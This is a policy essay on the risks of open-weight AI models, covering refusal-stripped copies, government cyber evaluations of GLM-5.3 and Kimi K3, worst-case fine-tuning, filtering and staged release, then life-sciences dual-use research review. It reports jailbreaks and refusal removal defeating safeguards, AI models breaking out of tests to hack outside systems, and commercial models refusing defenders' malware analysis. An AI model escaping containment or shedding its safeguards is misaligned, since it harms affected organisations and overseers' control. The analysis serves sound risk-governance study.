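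The pilot included only two stripped models, too few to represent thousands, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed. It tried each request once, with no follow-up, so its compliance rates for models with safeguards are probably too low. A model can also comply without giving useful help. To measure uplift, the organisation compared answers with what web searches turned up in a similar time. It found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. This finding is more worrying than a compliance rate, but it is based on each model's best answers and doesn't show how often a user would get such an answer.

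### What the newest open models can do

Removing a model's refusals adds no ability, so the danger of the modified copy depends on what the original model can do. The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights later that month. In between, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, evaluated it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A well-defended company would be a harder target, because the simulated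 network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write code that exploits 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so removing its refusals may have added little to its usefulness for cyberattacks.

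GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and was considerably stronger. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk's summary of the study. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

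GLM-5.3 refused when asked outright to attack a critical system. But simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After Anthropic's team modified GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals, it refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. At least for this model, removing the refusals seems to have done little harm to its abilities.

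Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. The American institute, CAISI, also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. The gap looks wider than in Anthropic's results partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

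Other estimates of the lag are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 slightly further behind. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix flaws using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

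These tests may understate what open models can do. AISI made no special effort to elicit the most from them and says its results are probably slightly low. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, who favours wide access, accepts in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing the safety training and then fine-tuning for attack work. Refusal removal and elicitation therefore reinforce each other.

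There is less evidence of actual harm. About a month after the GLM-5.3 weights were released, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public sign that much had changed. Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert still largely stands by it, but nervously, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. With the browser exploit described above, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

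Defenders have less time than they used to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The ban depends on a model's intended purpose, and people can strip a model without intending any of these uses. In early October 2026, the company removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

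Many other models stayed up. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still offered several models as "unrestricted" or stripped. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which refused just 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users had to accept conditions to download it. Other accounts openly marketed models for attacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by using it to generate working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

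The policy as written seems to cover models that openly advertise attacks, so leaving them up looks like a failure of enforcement. For models without such labels, the problem is the rule itself. An uploader can delete the word "offensive" from a model's name and post the same weights again, so a ban based on a model's purpose mostly restricts how uploaders describe it.

A platform could instead test how often a model refuses harmful requests. That would catch relabelled copies, but it would also catch raw pre-trained models, which haven't been trained to refuse, and small models that lack the knowledge to be dangerous. A more workable rule would apply only when a model both rarely refuses and scores high on a test of dangerous ability. Hugging Face would then have to run or commission those tests, at least for copies of the strongest open models.

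### Who needs a model that never refuses

Security researchers have practical reasons to use such models. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, which tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. NPR's interviewees also said that law enforcement can use altered models to simulate terrorist plots.

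The Hugging Face episode supports this case less than it might seem to. The company used GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and no report describes that copy as stripped. The episode shows that defenders benefit from a capable model that they can run privately and that refuses less readily. Someone could provide such a model without publishing a version that complies with every request.

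Other arguments concern who controls AI. The developer of the automatic tool objects that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will be locked in. This is a serious concern, and closed companies' refusals do sometimes block harmless work. But it is a better argument for letting people adjust a model's refusals than for removing all of them. Arditi, who told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn", takes a similar view. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, describes Arditi's call for research into a middle way that would let people customise models without stripping out every safeguard.

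Critics mostly object to mass distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws and that determined criminals could remove a model's restrictions themselves, but he considers offering finished copies to everyone a different matter. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. The known cases of misuse are anecdotal. On one cybercrime forum, for example, someone recommended the automatic tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls.

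Woodward's distinction probably matters most for the largest models. If a small model takes minutes to strip, removing stripped copies from a website inconveniences hardly anyone. Stripping GLM-5.3 costs over $1,000 and takes some experience, so a ready-made copy saves an attacker much more. A security researcher who loses that copy can still strip the model or apply for access elsewhere. Taking down stripped copies of the few most capable open models would inconvenience legitimate users relatively little, provided they can get access elsewhere.

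### Companies that run models for others

Tech Against Terrorism wants obligations to extend beyond the developer to hosting platforms and inference providers. It suggests that providers carry out proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Such checks could work because a model that needs a data centre has to be run by a company, which holds customers' account and payment details and has some ability to cut a customer off.

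How much a provider can see depends on what it sells. A company that offers a fixed menu of models has chosen each one, and can test them and monitor requests. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run, and inspecting their work would intrude on the privacy of all of them. A reasonable rule would require more of the first company than of the second. It would also have to define "stripped" models by how they behave in tests, not by what they are called.

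Customers could move to a provider in a country without such a duty. Open models receive less scrutiny than closed ones even in the United States, where the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but, as The Next Web notes, reportedly leaves out open ones.

Smaller models are a longer-term problem for provider checks. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of the model, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. If abilities like this reach models that fit on a personal computer, provider checks will miss them. An article in the security publication Lawfare predicts that this will happen and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should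 concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. That work is necessary whatever platforms do, but it takes time. Provider checks could slow some attackers in the meantime, as long as the strongest open models need rented hardware.

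## Testing and hardening models before release

Hosting platforms and inference providers deal with models that are already public. A developer can act before release by assuming that someone will apply every known technique to the model and deciding on that basis whether to publish the weights. This approach is the main alternative to governing techniques. It leaves researchers free to publish their methods and puts the burden on the few organisations that can train a strong model. For it to work, the developer has to find out what a capable attacker could do with the model and allow for techniques nobody has invented yet.

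### Worst-case fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the published version refuses harmful requests. That figure means little if people can remove the refusals. In a worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes a private copy of the model, as an attacker might, to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at dangerous tasks, then measures its performance on them.

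Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could train them to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained a copy of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained the model in two dangerous subjects: biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and cyberattacks, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

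They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged it to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of its improvement in biology came from no longer refusing requests and using the browser.

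The hacking scores hardly changed. On professional-level puzzles the gain was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its mistakes were general ones, such as mismanaging time limits and abandoning promising approaches. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system would probably be detected first.

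According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either subject. OpenAI published the weights.

A worst-case test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues could not rule out that a better-prepared attacker would get further than they did. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, that their scaffolds were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by further pre-training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

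I think comparison with rival models is the weakest basis for deciding to release a model. If every developer reasons that its model is only slightly more capable than what people can already download, a series of small steps could make open models dangerous even if no single release looked decisive. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

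A developer also has a commercial interest in passing its own test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends audits that give outsiders full access to the model so they can modify it as an attacker would. The institute's researchers rate these audits and careful choice of training data as the two most important measures for open-weight models.

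Worst-case testing still raises the question of whether to publish techniques, because whoever runs the test produces a more dangerous model and a method for making one. OpenAI described its method only in general terms and kept the fine-tuned weights private.

### The safety buffer

A worst-case test uses the techniques of the day, but people will keep applying new ones for as long as they have the weights. A safety buffer allows for this by setting the trigger for safeguards below the level that the developer considers dangerous. The size of the buffer depends on the compute-equivalent gain, G, that the developer expects from future techniques. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds s points on a test, then

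trigger = danger level − s × log₁₀ G

Suppose experts judge that a model would be dangerous if it scored 70 on a test of hazardous tasks, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Suppose also that new techniques improve a model each year as much as tripling its compute would, in line with Anthropic's informal estimate. Over two years, this is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, which adds about 19 points, so the trigger for further safeguards is 51. A model that scores 60 in a worst-case test today is below the danger level, but on this forecast it would reach 70 in a little over a year. The developer should therefore not publish the model's weights without further safeguards.

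How far ahead a developer needs to look depends on the kind of release. A company that keeps its model closed and repeats the test every six months needs to cover only six months of progress, a gain of about 1.7, so it could set the trigger at 65. People may use open weights for many years, and allowing for just three years of progress, a gain of 27, lowers the trigger to about 41. A model that is acceptable as a closed service could therefore be unacceptable to release with open weights.

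The forecast could easily be wrong. Progress may come in jumps. Reasoning training, with an estimated gain of about 10, would have used up the whole two-year buffer at once. An average gain can also mislead about a particular subject. OpenAI's fine-tuning improved gpt-oss much more at biology than at hacking, so a single buffer would have fitted at least one of them badly. The rate of 20 points per tenfold increase may not hold near the danger level, because success at long tasks can climb steeply once a model performs each step reliably.

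The buffer could also be too large. Future techniques may add less to finished models than past ones did, or may not work on old models at all. A very cautious trigger might block models far weaker than those anyone can already download, which would hurt legitimate users considerably while barely hindering attackers.

A buffer that is too small is harder to correct than one that is too large, because a developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot take them back. This seems a good reason to use a larger buffer for a model that would be the first open one at its capability level than for one that matches open models already available.

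### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

A developer can also try to make the model harder to misuse. Training it to refuse harmful requests leaves its knowledge in place, but the developer can filter hazardous documents out of the data before pre-training so that the model doesn't learn their contents. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, not just bring out a latent ability.

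In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion word fragments. One model got unfiltered text. For others, the researchers removed biology documents that might bear on weapons. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, more than 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

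The researchers measured the effect with a public test of biology facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tried a version that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

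The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text quickly weakened those added safeguards, but it did not affect the filtered models.

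10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the harmless test and documents they used cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering makes hazardous datasets more valuable to an attacker, which strengthens the case for restricting those datasets. The team published its code and models but withheld the documents its filter had removed.

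The known weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it receives at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects internally, largely prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together. They point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, which limits how much the model helps. That is reassuring when a model looks up single facts, but less so when an agent gathers and combines many sources.

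It is uncertain how well these results carry over to stronger models. The experiments used small models that could not act as assistants, and measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. This is probably because halving the data still leaves plenty to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed nearly everything they could identify.

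Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from mixed results that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to comply, which don't depend on precise facts. They leave open whether it can work for cyberattacks, where offensive and defensive knowledge overlap heavily. Filtering out everything useful to an attacker would probably also make the model a poor programmer. This gap is serious because the strongest evidence of danger from recent open models concerns cyberattacks.

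Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a finished model resist harmful fine-tuning, has worked less well. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that people could undo existing methods within minutes, using dozens of training examples. *Deep Ignorance* also describes an attempt to go further than filtering by teaching models false information about dangerous biology, but it brought no clear benefit, and the models' scores sometimes rose.

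Work published in 2026 has not much changed the outlook for tamper resistance. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, because researchers had been using different attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. That can still be worth doing, since a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove would stop many people who could pay a few thousand. For now, though, developers should not treat tamper resistance as a reason to shrink the safety buffer.

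### Releasing in tiers and stages

Developers have options between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered system in which how open a model is depends on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. They object that companies now decide case by case, so one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. Meta, for example, released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues also doubt that licence terms can replace decisions about how openly to release a model, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used a Meta model despite an explicit prohibition.

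In a staged release, the developer might first offer the model to selected testers, then to paying customers through its own servers, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. Before publishing the weights, it can watch how people use the model and still withdraw it.

If outsiders report few problems while a model's weights are withheld, that is good evidence that the model withstands prompting but weak evidence that it withstands techniques that need the weights. Giving outside researchers supervised access to the weights before general release would test those techniques better. Each stage also has to last long enough for people to find weaknesses. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 gave outsiders little time to discover how to remove the model's safeguards.

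### The American pre-release review

The United States has a review that could have filled this role. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order authorises no mandatory licensing. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology without counting as a covered model.

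The order doesn't mention open weights, but the framework that officials completed in August excludes them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework also says it does not restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told AI companies on August 4 that they were considering including open-weight models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not released the framework in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

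For closed models, the review may be less voluntary than it sounds. Conner points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If companies feel obliged to submit closed models while open ones are exempt, a developer can avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which nobody can then withdraw.

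MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test the successor less strictly. Some may object that people will strip the safeguards from an open model anyway. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. That reply is weak, because a company can refuse to fine-tune a closed model for a suspicious customer or cut the customer off. A better reply is that the government's review should measure what an open model can do without its safeguards.

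Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that people will soon make thousands of variants of an open model, so a test of the original could be out of date within days and still give users false confidence. He would rather test the systems that people actually run, including their tools and permissions. This is a good objection to testing only the published version, but it has less force against worst-case testing, where reviewers make the most dangerous variant they can and judge the release by that. A safety buffer would then account for later variants.

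The exemption may not help open-weight companies much, either. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some of these companies don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and that some people fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Including open models would still leave out many of the strongest ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government, so Chinese developers have little reason to take part. MacCarthy would require safety compliance for any model sold in the United States and ban models that fail. American hosting and cloud companies would have to obey a ban but foreign ones would not, so MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China.

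### Weights that people already have

Even a strict and universal review would apply only to unreleased models. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o too flattering, it went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for copies of its open-weight gpt-oss models that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone.

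The risk from these copies can rise even though their weights never change. In the worked example, a model that scored 60 at release became dangerous about a year later because techniques had improved. If its developer had ignored the buffer and published the model, a better release rule adopted afterwards would not affect it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss likewise measured what the model could do with the methods of mid-2025.

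Developers can do a little about models they have already released. The UK AI Security Institute suggests halting downloads, which slows the spread, and replacing a harmful model with a safer one so that people lose interest in the original. Neither measure stops someone who has kept a copy in order to misuse it. Developers or government institutes could also repeat the worst-case tests on widely downloaded models whenever an important technique appears, which would give defenders some warning.

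## How the life sciences review dangerous research

Rules on AI models leave researchers free to publish techniques that unlock more of the models' abilities. Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether to restrict the publication of findings, because a paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine maker and someone who wants to start an epidemic. The most worrying research of this kind is called dual-use research of concern, which means legitimate life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

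In the United States, people can intervene in dangerous research at four points. A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment. A committee at the researcher's own institution can demand changes to it. A journal editor can reject the paper or ask for cuts. The government can advise against publishing the details, or require an export licence before the authors send them abroad.

### The seven experiments of concern

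In early 2001, Australian scientists working on a contraceptive for rodents reported that their altered mousepox virus had killed even immunised mice. Some experts feared that the same method could make smallpox deadlier. *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of that autumn, American lawmakers first tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous microbes. Attention then moved to published research, and several prominent figures warned scientists that if they did not devise controls, others would impose harsher ones.

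In early 2003, a group of 32 journal editors, most of them based in the United States, agreed to review submissions for potential harm. They would change or reject a paper if that harm outweighed its potential benefit to society. The agreement was voluntary, and neither it nor the guidance that came later explained how to weigh harm against benefit.

Late that year, a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It proposed an earlier check, in which existing biosafety committees would review certain experiments before they began. The report listed seven kinds, namely experiments that would:

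- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on such research. People could misuse almost any biological research, so in 2007 the board proposed focusing on results that, based on current knowledge, someone could directly misapply. It called this smaller group "dual use research of concern".

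### Funders and institutions

Funders review research first, and a laboratory usually can't do an experiment it can't pay for. On March 29, 2012, the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research, which required federal agencies to review the projects they funded (Lev and Samimian-Darash, *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, 2014). A 2014 policy required institutions to set up review committees as well. Both policies applied only to projects that combined one of 15 listed microbes and toxins with one of seven kinds of experiment. Speakers quoted in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) objected that this covered some harmless work and missed dangerous work on anything unlisted.

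Policies issued in 2017 added a stricter review for projects in which researchers expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced to have pandemic potential. Before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could fund such a project, its parent department, Health and Human Services, weighed the risks and benefits and judged whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The department could ask for changes or advise against funding.

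GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed agents, but referred only four projects for the department's review between 2018 and July 2025. Three went ahead after researchers modified them or removed parts, and the fourth got no funding. These figures may understate the policy's effect, because NIH's infectious disease institute also let applicants avoid the department's review by dropping the risky work. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happened. GAO criticised the health agencies for sharing review outcomes with other officials but not with the public.

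Institutional committees see more detail. They decide whether a project meets the government's definition, then approve a plan to reduce the risk, which can cover how and when the researchers will communicate their results. NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal without the local committee's approval.

People who could restrict dangerous research in the life sciences have reasons not to. Elisa Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that reviewers may hesitate to complicate a colleague's project in case the colleague later does the same to them. Researchers and editors want to publish, and agencies may not want to restrict work they chose to fund. British researchers who held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 also found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their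 work.

In May 2024 the White House merged the separate policies into one. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as broader than the old rules but narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new policy deserved an A minus, though he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

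*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other staff who would have had to apply the policy. Participants supported its aims but found its wording so vague that two universities could apply the same rule differently, and they objected that it provided no funding. They never had to use it, because President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it on May 5, 2025, the day before it would have taken effect.

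### Journals

Journal editors see research after it is finished, and authors who refuse to make cuts can submit their paper elsewhere. Harris knew of only two manuscripts in over a decade that journals had rejected because editors and authors could not agree on removing sensitive information. One modelled anthrax attacks. The other dealt with how smallpox might evade diagnostic tests, and its author published it in another journal.

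Editors rarely flagged papers as security risks. Rappert reports that 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after the 2003 agreement went for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them on security grounds. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that six papers had needed a technical assessment in 2015 and 2016, and that none was rejected for risk.

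These figures may mean that very little biology is dangerous enough to withhold. They may also mean that editors do not recognise the dangerous papers, and there is decent evidence for this too. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which only 7.7% of 155 life-sciences journals had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. In a separate survey that Harris cites, nearly three-quarters of editors accepted a responsibility to consider biosecurity, but nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, a former member of the advisory board, told the National Academies that asking journals to do this screening was unfair because they lack the experience.

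Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because a funder that looked for possible misuse also found very little. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, flagged just two applications between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down on scientific merit. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories suggested another reason to the National Academies: researchers know the benefits of their work in detail but little about what an adversary might do with it, so they tend to discount the risk.

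### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had funded both studies. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. Before either paper appeared, Fouchier announced his result at an influenza conference and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

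The advisory board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and experimental details that would let others repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board did not think the benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring wild birds justified the security risk. The board could only advise, so the journals were still free to print everything.

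In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting heard unpublished information about the experiments and favoured publishing both papers in full after further work on explaining them to the public. In March, the board read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's with further changes to the text. Both papers appeared that year.

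Besides the revisions and the new information, there was an international agreement to consider. In 2011, after years of debate, countries had agreed to share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential. Harris reports that the board and the World Health Organization both worried that restricting the results could endanger that agreement. There was also no established way to give the full papers only to people who needed them, and in March the board urged the government to create one quickly.

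American policy made partial secrecy awkward. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, the government either left fundamental research open or classified it. Classifying these papers was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories. Deleting a paper's methods could also bring it under export controls, which exempt fundamental research that scientists publish and share widely. The authors might then need a licence to show the full version to foreign colleagues, even those working in the United States. Harris saw some merit in this, since a licensing office would at least have an orderly process for deciding who could see the details.

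*Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, doubted that anyone could decide who qualified, or that information sent to a university would stay confidential. Other scientists also need the methods to check a result and build on it. These are strong objections to journals running a secret distribution list, but they are weaker against a body set up for that purpose.

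The Dutch government barred Fouchier from sending the paper to *Science* until he had applied for and received an export licence. Fouchier regarded the work as basic research, which the rules exempted. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the work was exempt. The licence requirement was the only intervention in the dispute with legal force, and it delayed the paper without changing what was published.

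### Botulinum and horsepox

In 2013, researchers believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no available antitoxin could neutralise. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on it after the researchers agreed to leave out the genetic sequence. This seemed a good case for withholding, because the sequence was a small, separable part of the work and there was no treatment.

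Later work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The danger that had led the authors to withhold the sequence was therefore much smaller than they had thought. Their decision was still reasonable given what they knew, and they could reverse it. But withholding the sequence also made it harder for other laboratories to check the claim that justified withholding it, which supports Campbell's worry about redaction.

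In 2018, a team at the University of Alberta published a paper on building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Critics feared that it would help somebody recreate smallpox, which survives only in two secure laboratories. A US drug company had paid for the work, and *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* uses it as an example of research that American oversight misses because the government did not fund it. The journal was the main remaining check, and its editors chose to publish. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that reviewers also chose to publish the work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, the H5N1 papers and a later paper on another bird flu strain.

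### The policy of July 2026

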